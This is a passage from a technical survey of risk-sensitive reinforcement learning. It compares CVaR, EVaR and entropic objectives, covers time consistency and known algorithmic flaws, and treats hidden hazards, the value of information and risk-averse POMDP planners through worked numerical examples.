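- doubling the stakes doubles the score
- two gambles together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores.

CVaR and EVaR are coherent. Mean-variance violates monotonicity, as the lottery ticket shows. The entropic measure violates positive homogeneity, which requires the score to double when the stakes double. At β = 0.1, doubling the stakes of the gamble changes its score from −8.3 to −54.

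VaR lacks the fourth property, so it fails to reward diversification (Gagne and Dayan, 2021, *Two steps to risk sensitivity*). Suppose an agent splits its stake evenly between two independent copies of the gamble. The chance of losing the full 50 drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one loss rises to almost 2%. At a level of 1.5%, VaR therefore falls from 2 to −24, while CVaR improves from −32.7 to −24.2.

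Every coherent measure can also be written as the lowest mean over a set of alternative probability distributions, which is called its dual form. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. At 5% the limit is a factor of 20, so the worst case raises the probability of the loss from 1% to 20%. The mean is then 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 2 = −8.4, the same as before. EVaR instead limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. At 5%, the probability of the loss can then rise to 77%.

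The entropic measure can be interpreted similarly, with a penalty in place of a fixed limit. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, write it as a game in which an opponent changes the probabilities to lower the agent's mean return, but incurs a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence between the changed and original probabilities. They use this to bound how often the agent's return can be poor if the real environment differs somewhat from the training environment.

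In another experiment, agents learned to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart and were then tested with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The risk-neutral agent did much worse when the length changed, and the risk-sensitive one handled the change better. The theory doesn't strictly cover this test, because the cart and pole move deterministically. A new length produces movements that had zero probability in training, and reweighting leaves that probability at zero.

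### Risk measures in the two-speed example

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent in the two-speed example can see that h is 0.01. Going slow at every step always returns 100. Going fast at every step returns 100.5 on average, so a risk-neutral agent slightly prefers to go fast.

CVaR at 20% strongly favors always slow. The worst fifth of the fast runs end within about 22 steps and return about 21 on average, against 100 for slow. Even at a level of 99%, always slow scores higher, because the fast policy's small advantage in mean return depends on its longest runs.

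An entropic agent also prefers the slow policy at any β above about 0.0003. The threshold for the one-shot gamble was 0.023. The fast policy's returns have a standard deviation of 57, compared with 5 for the gamble, and β has to be chosen to suit the scale of the returns. Moving an entropic agent to a task with larger rewards without changing β makes it more cautious. CVaR's level does not depend on the units of reward.

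*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent values something other than reward. A robot tries to spend its time as evenly as possible across three rooms, but entering one of them may damage it beyond repair. The entropic measure favours a policy that tries the dangerous room when β is low, and one that alternates between the other two when β is high.

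### Plans that the agent abandons

If a policy maximises expected return from the start, the rest of it still maximises expected return from every later point. This property is called time consistency, and CVaR doesn't have it.

Gagne and Dayan show this with a two-stage lottery and an agent that uses CVaR at 10%. With probability 0.9 the agent receives 2 and the game ends. Otherwise it reaches a second stage, where it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

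At the start, the outcomes that reach the second stage are exactly the worst 10%, so CVaR at 10% depends only on their average. The gamble averages 0.7 and the sure option 0, so the agent plans to gamble. But if it reaches the second stage and applies CVaR at 10% again, it considers only the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes. The gamble now scores −2, so the agent takes the sure 0 instead of gambling as planned.

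The entropic measure avoids this problem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports a known result about law-invariant measures, which depend only on the probability distribution of the return. Under fairly general assumptions, the only time-consistent ones are the entropic measure and its limits, the mean and the worst case. Of these, only the two limits are also coherent. A designer who wants a measure between the mean and the worst case therefore has to give up coherence, time consistency or law invariance.

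Even with the entropic measure, discounting makes the best policy depend on time as well as state. Multiplying a return by γ has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by γ, so the agent becomes less averse to risk as the episode goes on. At γ = 0.99, its effective β after 100 steps is 37% of its original value.

### Why static CVaR needs the running total

In the lottery, the agent can keep to its original plan if it fixes a target at the start. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott turned this idea into a general method in 2011. It uses another formula for CVaR, which is the highest value, over all targets z, of:

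z − (1/α) · E[max(z − G, 0)]

The expectation is the average shortfall of the return G below the target z. Once z is fixed, the agent only has to minimise that shortfall, which is an ordinary expected-value problem. With a target of 2 in the lottery, the sure 0 leaves a shortfall of 2, and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. The agent therefore gambles, as it planned, and the formula gives 2 − (0.1 × 1.3)/0.1 = 0.7.

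When rewards arrive along the way, the shortfall also depends on what the agent has already earned. An agent with a target of 50 may choose differently with 45 in hand than with 10, even in the same state. Bäuerle and Ott therefore added the running total to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this quantity the stock, c, and update it after each reward r:

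new c = (c + r) / γ

For CVaR, the stock can start at −z, so it measures how far the agent still is from its target z. Dividing the stock by γ at each step keeps it in the same units as future rewards. The agent can then choose its action from the current state and stock, without the rest of its history. If the state is hidden, the agent also needs a belief about the state.

The designer still has to search over targets, and the running total is continuous and may have no natural upper limit. If no reward is negative, nothing that happens after the agent's total has passed the target can create a shortfall, so the objective no longer gives the agent any reason to avoid termination. A designer can deal with this by using expected return to break ties.

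### A shortcut that fails

Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). Their agent tracks a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of a running total. After each step, it multiplies the level by the factor that the worst-case reweighting applies to the probability of the state it has reached. In the lottery, the reweighting multiplies the probability of the second stage by 10, so the level rises from 0.1 to 1 and the agent gambles as planned.

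A number between 0 and 1 is easy to divide into a grid, and one computation seemed to give the best policy for every starting level. Many later papers built on the method, including one that extended it, without proof, to agents that are unsure of their model.

Hau and colleagues showed that the method can give the wrong answer no matter how fine the grid is. In their counterexample, the agent uses CVaR at 50% and starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. In the second, it receives a reward of 10.

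If the agent takes the sure 0, the worst half of outcomes is exactly those from the first state, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half contains all the losses of 50 and some of the payments of 10, so CVaR is −14. The best achievable score is therefore 0, but the method computes 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices. In reality, the agent commits to an action before the worst-case reweighting, but the method lets it choose afterward. The agent can then take the gamble, which averages 40, if the reweighting puts all its weight on the first state, and the guaranteed 0 if it puts less weight there. The computed value of 4 relies on both responses, but a real agent has to choose one.

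In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) proved that the method never underestimates the CVaR of a policy that depends on the risk level, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also proved that no amount of computation can produce a single policy that is optimal for all starting levels. In a version of the counterexample with three actions in the first state, the best action is different for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. But the agent reaches that state with a risk level of 0.5 in all three cases, so a policy based only on the state and the risk level can't distinguish between them. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting level.

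Chow and colleagues' formula is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy that ignores the risk level, and Hau and colleagues proved that a similar method works for optimising VaR. The flaw does not affect methods that use the running total, so they remain the safer choice for static CVaR despite the extra computation.

### Applying the measure at every step

Everything so far has used static CVaR, which scores the total return once. Iterated CVaR avoids time inconsistency by applying the measure again at each step. In a Bellman equation, CVaR takes the place of the average over next states:

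V(s) = R(s, a) + γ · CVaR_α[V(s′)]

*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) recommends reading such a nested objective from the inside out, starting with the last stage. The agent can compute it backwards like an ordinary value function, without keeping a running total, but the result no longer depends only on the distribution of returns. Rigter notes that iterated risk can be much more conservative than static risk and is harder to interpret.

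The dual reading explains why iterated CVaR is more cautious. Static CVaR can multiply the probability of a whole run by at most 1/α, but iterated CVaR can apply that factor at every step, so three unlucky steps at a level of 10% can become 1,000 times as likely. Gagne and Dayan show the effect by adding to their lottery a path on which three further 10% events in a row lead to a payoff of −5. The chance of this from the start is 1 in 10,000, but iterated CVaR at 10% treats each of the unlikely events as certain, so the agent prefers a sure loss of 4 to the lottery.

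The gap between the two measures can widen as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent plays the opening gamble 100 times, and a loss doesn't end the run. Iterated CVaR at 5% counts every play as −8.4, for a total of −840. The worst 5% of runs average between three and four losses, so static CVaR is about +21. The sure payment would give 100, so an agent using either measure refuses the gamble. Over 1,000 plays, static CVaR rises to about 1,100, more than the sure 1,000, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. Iterated CVaR falls to −8,400.

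Iterated CVaR is not always the more pessimistic measure, though. In the two-speed example at a level of 20%, it multiplies the hazard of each fast step by five, so the agent goes fast only if:

h < α · (1 − γ) / γ

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.2%, a fifth of the risk-neutral threshold. With h at 1%, the always-fast policy scores 2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 34. Its static score is lower, at 21, because static CVaR counts only the runs that end within about 22 steps. Under a hazard of 5% per step, about a third of runs would last longer than that.

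Gagne and Dayan compared the approaches in a small gridworld. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling off the bottom. Moves to the right are twice as likely to slip downwards. At a CVaR level of 18%, an agent that keeps to its original plan heads for the right-hand exit from every square. An agent that reapplies static CVaR at each step sets off to the right but turns back if it slips down a row. An agent that uses iterated CVaR leaves by the left at once. The first agent's part of the comparison is less secure, because Gagne and Dayan computed its policy with Chow and colleagues' method before Hau and colleagues published their counterexample.

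### Training agents on these objectives

A learning agent has to estimate its risk measure from samples, and each objective creates its own difficulties.

The entropic measure has a convenient Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s, a) − (1/β) · log E[e^(−βV(s′))]

Taking the logarithm of a sample average gives a biased estimate. An agent can remove the bias by learning e^(−βV) directly, but this quantity quickly becomes unmanageable. With β = 1 and a return of 200, it is about 10⁻⁸⁷.

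In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) tested this approach on the pole-balancing task with four values of β, two risk-averse and two risk-seeking. The learned values and the training signal almost vanished with the risk-averse settings and exploded with the risk-seeking ones, and the agent learned to balance the pole with only one of the four. Their own method has the network represent the logarithm of the exponential value, and it rescales and clips the updates. It succeeded with all four settings. The task is deterministic, so this experiment tested numerical stability rather than caution. Their full algorithm also learned risk-sensitive policies in harder simulated control tasks with added risks.

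Su and colleagues avoid the bias differently. They express the entropic measure as the number that minimises an expected loss, which an agent can approach one sample at a time, as in ordinary Q-learning. With the standard loss for this measure, an outcome that differs from the estimate by z moves the estimate in proportion to 1 − e^(−βz) instead of z. At β = 0.1, an outcome 52 points better than expected counts as about +1, and one 52 points worse counts as about −180. The agent therefore reacts strongly to rare disasters, but a single one can make its estimate very inaccurate. Su and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges if the differences are bounded and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

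Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the mean. An agent can then calculate CVaR from each distribution and pick the action with the best score. However, an agent that does this at each step is re-evaluating static CVaR, so it can abandon its plans like the agent in the lottery. Learning the distribution doesn't solve this by itself. Ávila Pires and colleagues explain that, without the stock, distributional dynamic programming can optimise only the objectives that classic dynamic programming can.

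With the stock added, their method works for CVaR and several other objectives, with guarantees on how close it comes to the best policy. They also built a deep-learning agent, DηN (pronounced "din"), which combines an existing distributional algorithm with the stock. They tested it in gridworlds and on the Atari game Pong, where one trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on its initial stock. The Pong experiment shows that the method can control returns in a complex environment, but it doesn't test rare catastrophes.

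Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) credits Aviv Tamar and colleagues with a 2015 gradient formula for CVaR. The agent runs a batch of episodes and estimates VaR from them. For each episode whose return falls below VaR, it makes the actions taken less likely, in proportion to the shortfall. Episodes above VaR contribute nothing, so at a level of 5% the agent learns from only 5 of every 100 episodes.

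The waste is worse when the catastrophe is much rarer than the level. If the catastrophe happens in one episode in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none, and the update then doesn't reflect the risk. One response is to use extreme-value methods, which extrapolate from moderately bad outcomes to worse ones.

### The agent that ended its run to avoid risk

A risk measure can also produce the outcome that its designer wanted to prevent. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) penalises variation in the individual rewards instead of the total. At each time step, its measure penalises squared deviations from the average reward among runs that are still going. This suits a trader who must report profits and losses every period.

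One experiment tested risk-sensitive agents in a gridworld where each ordinary step costs 1, reaching the goal earns 35 and hitting an obstacle costs 35. Reaching the goal or hitting an obstacle ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 35 steps, and 8% of moves are random. Agents with little aversion to risk took the shortest path, while the most risk-averse agents headed straight into an obstacle.

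Cacciamani and colleagues consider this reasonable, and perhaps more coherent than the long detours to the goal that other methods typically produce. An agent that cares mostly about avoiding variation would stay far from the obstacles and wander for the full 35 steps. It would lose 35 that way anyway, or more if a random move took it into an obstacle, so it does better to accept the loss at once. Some moderately averse agents also behaved strangely: they reached the square next to the goal, then made two unnecessary moves before entering, because an early +35 counted as a deviation from what they expected at that step.

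The first remedy was a monotone version of the measure, which reduces the penalty for unexpectedly high rewards. With it, agents took a safer route to the goal at some fairly high levels of risk aversion, but the most risk-averse agents still drove into the obstacle.

The measure also misses risk that comes from termination. Cacciamani and colleagues point out that it assigns no risk to a fixed sequence of rewards that stops at a random time. The fast policy in the two-speed example produces such a sequence, so its penalty is zero although its total return varies widely.

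A better candidate is a coherent measure of the total return, which counts everything the agent loses when a run ends early. Su and colleagues apply EVaR to the undiscounted total and show that the best policy then depends only on the current state. They tested their algorithm on a cliff-walking task, but not on this gridworld. A rough calculation with CVaR suggests that such a measure would favor a detour over driving into the obstacle. Suppose the detour reaches the goal on the twelfth move in 95% of runs, for a return of 24, and otherwise ends in an obstacle with a return of −40. The CVaR at the 20% level, which is the average return over the worst 20% of runs, is then 8 for the detour and about −35 for driving into the obstacle.

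Below a level of about 5%, however, the agent would still choose the obstacle over the detour. This is partly because the rewards penalize a full episode of waiting as much as a crash. If the penalty for a crash were 100, an agent too cautious to try for the goal would do better to stay away from the obstacles and wait, unless it considered only the worst possible outcome.

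## What changes when the agent cannot see how dangerous its situation is?

An agent that cannot see its hazard may take a risk that it would refuse if it could see the hazard, even when the chance of termination on the next step is the same. Suppose γ is 0.99 in the two-speed example. With probability 0.2, the agent is in a dangerous world, where each fast step ends the run with probability 0.05. Otherwise it is in a safe world, where fast steps never end the run. The world doesn't change during the run, and the agent can't see which one it is in.

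The first fast step has a 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% chance of ending the run, the same as when the agent knows that h is 0.01. With the known hazard, always fast was worth 100.5 and always slow 100, so the choice was almost even. With the hidden hazard, always fast is worth:

- in the dangerous world: 2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = 33.6
- in the safe world: 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200
- on average: 0.2 × 33.6 + 0.8 × 200 = 166.7

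The difference arises because all the risk is in one world. Under a known hazard of 1%, only 37% of fast runs last 100 steps. Here 80% do, because runs in the safe world last forever. A risk-neutral agent therefore goes fast whenever the probability of danger is below 60%. At 60%, the first step carries a hazard of 3%, three times the highest known hazard the agent would accept.

Using CVaR at a low level changes the agent's choice. Every fast run in the dangerous world eventually ends, so it returns less than the 200 of a fast run in the safe world. The worst 20% of fast runs are therefore those in the dangerous world. CVaR at 20% is 33.6 for always fast, and the agent goes slow. At a higher level α, CVaR equals the ordinary mean with the probability of danger raised from 0.2 to 0.2/α. At 30%, the raised probability is 67%, which is above the 60% limit, so the agent still goes slow; always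 fast would score 89. At 50%, the raised probability is 40%, and the agent goes fast. When the hazard was known, an agent using CVaR went slow even at a level of 99%.

### Survival as evidence

The agent has no warning light here, so it can learn about its world only by going fast and surviving, which always counts as evidence of safety. After n fast steps, the probability that the world is dangerous is:

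0.2 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.8)

The agent's estimated probability of being in the dangerous world falls from 20% at the start to 8.2% after it survives 20 fast steps and 1.9% after 50. These estimates are accurate on average, since 8.2% of the agents that survive 20 fast steps are in the dangerous world. But 36% of the agents in the dangerous world survive that long, and all of them estimate a 0.4% chance of termination on the next fast step when the actual chance is still 5%.

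An agent using CVaR at the 20% level moves slowly from the start. Slow steps give it no information about whether it is in danger, so after a thousand steps it still puts the probability of danger at 20%. In four runs out of five, it earns 100 when it could safely have earned 200.

### What a test is worth

Now suppose the agent can give up some return to run a test that reveals which world it is in. It would then go slow in the dangerous world and fast in the safe one. The most return it should give up is its score with the test, before subtracting that amount, minus its score without the test.

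| CVaR level | Choice without the test | Score without the test | Score with a free test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | slow | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | slow | 100 | 133.3 | 33.3 |
| 33.3% | almost indifferent | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 50% | fast | 133.4 | 160 | 26.6 |
| 100% (risk-neutral) | fast | 166.7 | 180 | 13.3 |

The test has value only if it can change what the agent does. Without it, the risk-neutral agent would go fast in the dangerous world, which occurs in one run out of five. Going slow there instead gains 66.4 in each of those runs. The agent at 30% would go slow everywhere without the test. With it, the agent can go fast in the safe world, so a third of the outcomes it counts return 200 instead of 100. The agent at 20% would also go fast when the test indicates the safe world, but it gains nothing by its own measure, because it counts only the runs in the dangerous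 world, where it goes slow with or without the test.

Economists have found the same rise and fall for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020), in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, studied patients deciding whether to have a treatment that helps the sick but harms the healthy. More risk-averse patients accept treatment at a lower probability of disease. When the disease is rare, a perfect test is worth more to them than to less risk-averse patients, because it can prevent the worst outcome, an untreated illness. When the disease is common, the test is worth less to them because they would have the treatment anyway.

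*Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* (Abbas, Bakır and colleagues, 2013) proves a related result for investments. If two people would both refuse an investment without further information, the more risk-averse one values information less, but if both would accept, the more risk-averse one values perfect information more. The peak in the table falls where the agent is almost indifferent, and *The value of information and intensity of preference* (2008) also places the greatest value of information, measured in utility, at indifference. None of these proofs covers CVaR, but the calculations here follow the same pattern.

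The pattern for perfect tests need not hold for imperfect ones, as Abbas and colleagues also found for information that only narrows down the outcome. If a warning light is right 80% of the time in either world, a single warning raises the probability of danger to 50%. That is still below the risk-neutral agent's limit of 60%, so the agent goes fast anyway and the reading is worth nothing. The reading is also worth nothing at every other CVaR level. A light that is right 90% of the time is worth about 4 to the risk-neutral agent but only 2.2 to the agent at 30%, whereas the perfect test is worth more to the agent at 30%. If the agent at 30% follows this light, it goes slow after a warning in 26% of runs and misses the danger in another 2%. Safe fast runs then make up only 2 of the 30 percentage points that it counts, compared with 10 under the perfect test.

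### Three places for a risk measure

In an MDP, a designer can apply CVaR once to the total return or again at every step. Hidden state adds a third possibility. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, compare the three. In terms of rewards, where b is the current belief and b′ the next one, they are:

- total return: CVaR[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]
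- future beliefs: V(b) = (average of R(s, a) over b) + γ · CVaR[V(b′)]
- current state: V(b) = (CVaR of R(s, a) over b) + γ · E[V(b′)]

The second is iterated CVaR with beliefs in place of states, which Pariente and Indelman (2026) use in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*. The third, their newer proposal, applies CVaR to the agent's uncertainty about the current state.

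The three disagree about the hidden hazard. Always slow scores 100 under all of them, and always fast scores:

| Where CVaR applies | Level 20% | Level 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 33.6 | 89 |
| Future beliefs | 83 | 110 |
| Current state | 166.7 | 166.7 |

At 30%, the agent goes slow under the first objective and fast under the other two. Iterated CVaR increases the probability assigned to termination at each step but doesn't alter the agent's belief about which world it is in, so each step it survives still lowers its estimate of the danger at the usual rate. CVaR of the total return instead increases the probability assigned to the dangerous world itself, for the whole run.

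The current-state version has no effect here because a fast step gives a reward of 2 in both worlds. The danger reduces only future reward, and the formula averages over the future. The designer can correct this by subtracting a penalty when the run ends. With a penalty of 100, the expected reward for a fast step is −3 in the dangerous world and 2 in the safe one. Always going fast then scores 83 at the 20% level, so the agent goes slow. A risk-neutral agent with the same penalty still goes fast.

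Averaging over the belief first can hide a rare bad state. Suppose a robot has to cross a floor once and believes that it is wet with probability 1%. Going fast returns 2 on a dry floor and −50 on a wet one. Going slow returns 1 on a dry floor and −40 on a wet one. The average for going fast is 1.48, and the second formula treats this as a fixed number, so the score is 1.48 at every CVaR level. Applying CVaR at 5% to the return itself gave −8.4 for the same gamble.

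This also distorts the value of information. Suppose a free test tells the robot whether the floor is wet before it crosses, and ignore discounting. With the test, it returns 2 on a dry floor and −40 on a wet one, so it can never do worse than it would by guessing. At a level of 5%, its best scores are:

| Where CVaR applies | Cross without testing | Test first | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
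| Total return | −7.2 | −6.4 | 0.8 |
| Future beliefs | 1.48 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Current state | −7.2 | 1.58 | 8.8 |

Under iterated CVaR, the robot would give up reward to avoid the test, because the formula gives no weight to the wet floor while it is hidden in the belief and heavy weight once the test could reveal it. The current-state version makes the opposite mistake by weighting the wet floor heavily before the test and then averaging over the possible results, so the robot would give up too much reward to take the test.

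Only CVaR of the actual total return gives the test a sensible value. Pariente and Indelman's formula for the first option instead adds up rewards that are already averaged over the belief. In this example, it would give the same scores as iterated CVaR.

The current-state version, however, can be used with any ordinary POMDP planner by changing only how the planner calculates each reward. It is also more accurate when the hidden state persists than when it changes. If the robot crosses the floor fast ten times and the floor stays either wet or dry throughout, the ten scores sum to −84, which equals the CVaR of the total. If the floor is wet or dry independently each time, the scores still sum to −84, but the CVaR of the total is only −37.

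### What the agent has to remember

A risk-neutral agent can choose well from its belief alone because expectation is linear. The expected return is the expected past reward plus the expected future reward, and the agent can no longer change the first term. Laschos and colleagues give this linearity as the reason the belief is a sufficient summary of the past.

An exponential objective multiplies instead of adding. An entropic agent minimises the average of e^(−β · return), which for a run in hidden state s splits into two factors:

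e^(−β · past reward) × e^(−β · future reward)

If the past reward differs between hidden states, the first factor changes how much weight each state receives. Otherwise, the factor is a constant and does not affect the choice.

Suppose two agents with β = 0.1 can't observe their rewards, and each considers hidden states A and B equally likely. The first has earned 20 if the state is A and nothing if it is B. For the second, these amounts are reversed. Both can now accept a bet that pays 5 in A and loses 3 in B. For the first agent, past reward multiplies the weight of A by e^(−2), or 0.135, which leaves A with 12% of the total weight and B with 88%. It refuses the bet because the loss would come in the state where it has earned nothing. The second agent's weights are reversed, so it accepts. Their best choices differ even though they have the same belief about the state and the same probability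 of having earned 20.

The remedy for the exponential case is a reweighted belief w, which James and colleagues call an information state. Zhang, Chen and Huang (2024), in *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation*, write its update for a finite number of states. For a risk-averse agent, and leaving out a scaling constant, it is:

w′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · e^(−βR(s, a)) · w(s)

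The information state is the numerator of Bayes' rule with one extra factor, which gives more weight to states where the last reward was low. James and colleagues proved that an agent can act optimally using only the information state. When rewards come only at the end, the extra factor disappears and the update is the ordinary one. Noorani and colleagues describe the solution in two parts. The agent updates the information state forwards in time as it acts, and a second equation, solved beforehand, backwards in time, gives the best action for each information state.

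Most other utility functions don't split into factors, so the agent has to remember more. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2015) handles the general case by having the agent track the joint distribution of the hidden state and the reward so far, plus the current discount if rewards are discounted. The same information is enough for CVaR once the target is fixed, because the agent then only has to minimise the expected shortfall below that target.

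Between these two cases are utilities that are sums of exponentials, for which Laschos and colleagues track one reweighted belief per exponential. With ten hidden states and three exponentials, that is 30 numbers. Bäuerle and Rieder's method would need 10,000 numbers if the possible totals were divided into 1,000 intervals. Laschos and colleagues' method can also handle utilities that sums of exponentials approximate closely, but not CVaR's shortfall, which has a sharp corner at the target that these sums can't reproduce.

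| Objective | Reward so far is known | Reward so far depends on the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | belief | belief |
| Entropic | belief | reweighted belief |
| Sum of exponentials | belief and running total | one reweighted belief per exponential |
| General utility, or CVaR with a fixed target | belief and running total | joint distribution of state and total |

With discounting, every objective except expected return also needs the current discount, or equivalently the time. Bäuerle and Rieder proved that the middle column is enough when rewards don't depend on the hidden state. The two-speed example meets this condition, since the reward is 2 for fast and 1 for slow in both worlds. Laschos and colleagues describe a common workaround for other problems, which is to assume that the agent can observe its running total. This simplifies planning, but the agent may not be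 able to measure that total. A delivery robot, for example, might not find out until much later whether it has been damaging its parcels.

### How hard the problem is

Zhang and colleagues note that planning and learning in general POMDPs are intractable even without risk aversion. Risk-neutral planning corresponds to CVaR at a level of 100%, or to the entropic measure as β approaches zero, so a method that efficiently solved the risk-sensitive problem for every setting would also solve the risk-neutral problem.

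Planning quickly becomes harder as the agent looks further ahead. Pariente and Indelman's most thorough planner for iterated CVaR tries every action from every belief it reaches and samples several next beliefs for each. With two actions and ten samples, looking ten steps ahead produces about ten trillion beliefs at the last step. Ordinary planners of this type have the same problem, but with iterated CVaR the bound on estimation error also includes a factor of 1/α for every step ahead. At α = 0.2, these factors multiply to almost ten million over ten steps. The corresponding bound for the current-state version doesn't depend on α, although a separate bound, for representing the belief with a limited number of samples, contains 1/α once.

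An agent that has to learn the probabilities needs more data as its aversion to risk increases. Zhang and colleagues studied an entropic agent that earns between 0 and 1 per step and can look up the hidden states after each episode. They proved that it can learn a nearly optimal policy from a number of episodes that contains the factor:

[(e^(βH) − 1) / (βH)]²

where H is the length of an episode. This factor is about 3 when βH is 1 and almost 5 million when βH is 10, which corresponds to β = 0.1 and episodes of 100 steps. Some exponential growth is unavoidable, because earlier work had established an exponential lower bound even for agents that see the state.

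By contrast, the data requirement grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and observations. The amount of computation grows much faster, because the algorithm calculates a value for every possible history. With two actions and two observations, there are about a trillion histories after 20 steps.

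## How well do current methods act on hidden danger?

Current methods can steer an agent away from hidden danger in small simulated tasks, with a loss in mean return that ranges from none to large. There is little evidence yet about rare catastrophes, because the penalties in these tests are either common or small. Planning methods are given the probabilities and only have to compute what to do, while learning methods must estimate them from experience.

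### Planning with iterated CVaR

An online planner chooses each action by simulating possible futures from its current belief. It usually represents the belief with particles, a weighted sample of the states it might be in. Two common planners of this kind are POMCPOW, which simulates one state at a time, and PFT-DPW, which simulates whole sets of particles. Pariente and Indelman adapted both to iterated CVaR. Before each move, the adapted planner:

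1. picks an action to try, favouring actions with high estimated values or few trials so far
2. simulates an observation and updates the belief, which either adds a branch to a tree of possible futures or follows an existing one
3. repeats this until it reaches its planning depth, which was ten steps in the tests
4. works back up the tree, setting each action's value to its average immediate reward plus the CVaR of the values of the next beliefs
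5. starts again from the top until its time runs out, then takes the action with the highest value.

The main change is in the fourth step. An ordinary planner can update a running average after every simulation, but CVaR depends on all the sampled values, so the planner has to recalculate it. Pariente and Indelman also replaced the usual rule for deciding when to try a neglected action, because that rule assumes values are averages. They proved error bounds for simpler algorithms that sample the same number of next beliefs everywhere, but not for these two planners.

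They tested the planners at a CVaR level of 10% on two standard problems. In Laser Tag, a robot with noisy range sensors earns 200 for catching an opponent and loses 5 in danger areas. In Light-Dark, a robot that can locate itself well only near beacons earns 100 for reaching a goal. Hitting an obstacle costs 30 and ends the episode. The estimated iterated CVaR over 200 episodes was:

| Planner | Laser Tag | Light-Dark |
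|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | −15.1 | −25.7 |
| POMCPOW with iterated CVaR | −12.5 | −16.7 |
| PFT-DPW | −26.0 | −37.7 |
| PFT-DPW with iterated CVaR | −16.3 | −18.5 |

The improvements are clear, but the measure is crude. The planner looked only three steps ahead and sampled five next beliefs at each step, so the worst 10% of the samples was just the worst one. A next belief with a probability of 1% would appear among five samples only about 5% of the time. The Light-Dark test also used a discount factor of 0.5, which made a goal five steps away worth about 3 points. The penalty could therefore lower the robot's return much more than losing the rest of its run could. Pariente and Indelman did not report mean returns for this experiment.

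### Checking a plan with a cheaper sensor model

Simulating a complicated sensor can take up much of a planner's time. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, replace the accurate sensor model with a cheaper one and calculate how far wrong the result could be. They use static CVaR. Before the run, the agent samples a set of states and measures how much the two models disagree in each. During the run, it:

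1. simulates returns under the cheap model
2. adds up the disagreement over the states it expects to visit, to get a total ε
3. calculates the lowest and highest CVaR that the accurate model could give
4. discards any plan whose highest possible CVaR is below another plan's lowest.

The total ε limits how much the two models can differ in the probability that the return falls below any given value. In the worst case, a share ε of the probability moves to the worst possible return. This gives the lower bound:

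(ε/α) · worst return + (1 − ε/α) · CVaR at level α − ε under the cheap model

Suppose the faster model predicts a return of 2 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01. With α at 5% and ε at 1%, the bound is 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × (−11) = −18.8. This is what CVaR would be if the −50 return had a probability of 2%. Once ε reaches α, the bound is the worst return.

The method distinguished a safe sequence of actions from a dangerous one in Light-Dark, Laser Tag and Push, a task in which a robot pushes an object to a target. It was about 21, 9 and 8 times as fast, respectively, as a comparable calculation with the accurate model. In Light-Dark, it also distinguished a trained neural-network policy from the dangerous sequence, about five times as fast.

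However, the estimates of ε were 0.36 to 0.38 in Light-Dark, 0.52 to 0.53 in Laser Tag and 0.20 to 0.24 in Push, all well above a risk level of 10%. When ε exceeds the risk level, the agent falls back on the worst and best returns among its own simulations as bounds. These still separated the two sequences, but with ε at 0.38, the theorem guarantees each bound with a probability of only about 59%, instead of 95%. A catastrophe too rare to appear in the simulations would not affect the bounds. Since the experiment compared sequences chosen in advance, it does not measure how much expected return the agent loses by being cautious.

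### Making an ordinary planner cautious

The newest of the three methods, which applies CVaR only to the current reward, requires the smallest change. For each action, Pariente and Indelman's planner takes the lowest-reward particles that make up 10% of the total weight and uses their average reward as the action's reward. The rest of the planner works unchanged because an ordinary planner needs only a bounded reward for each belief and action, however it is computed.

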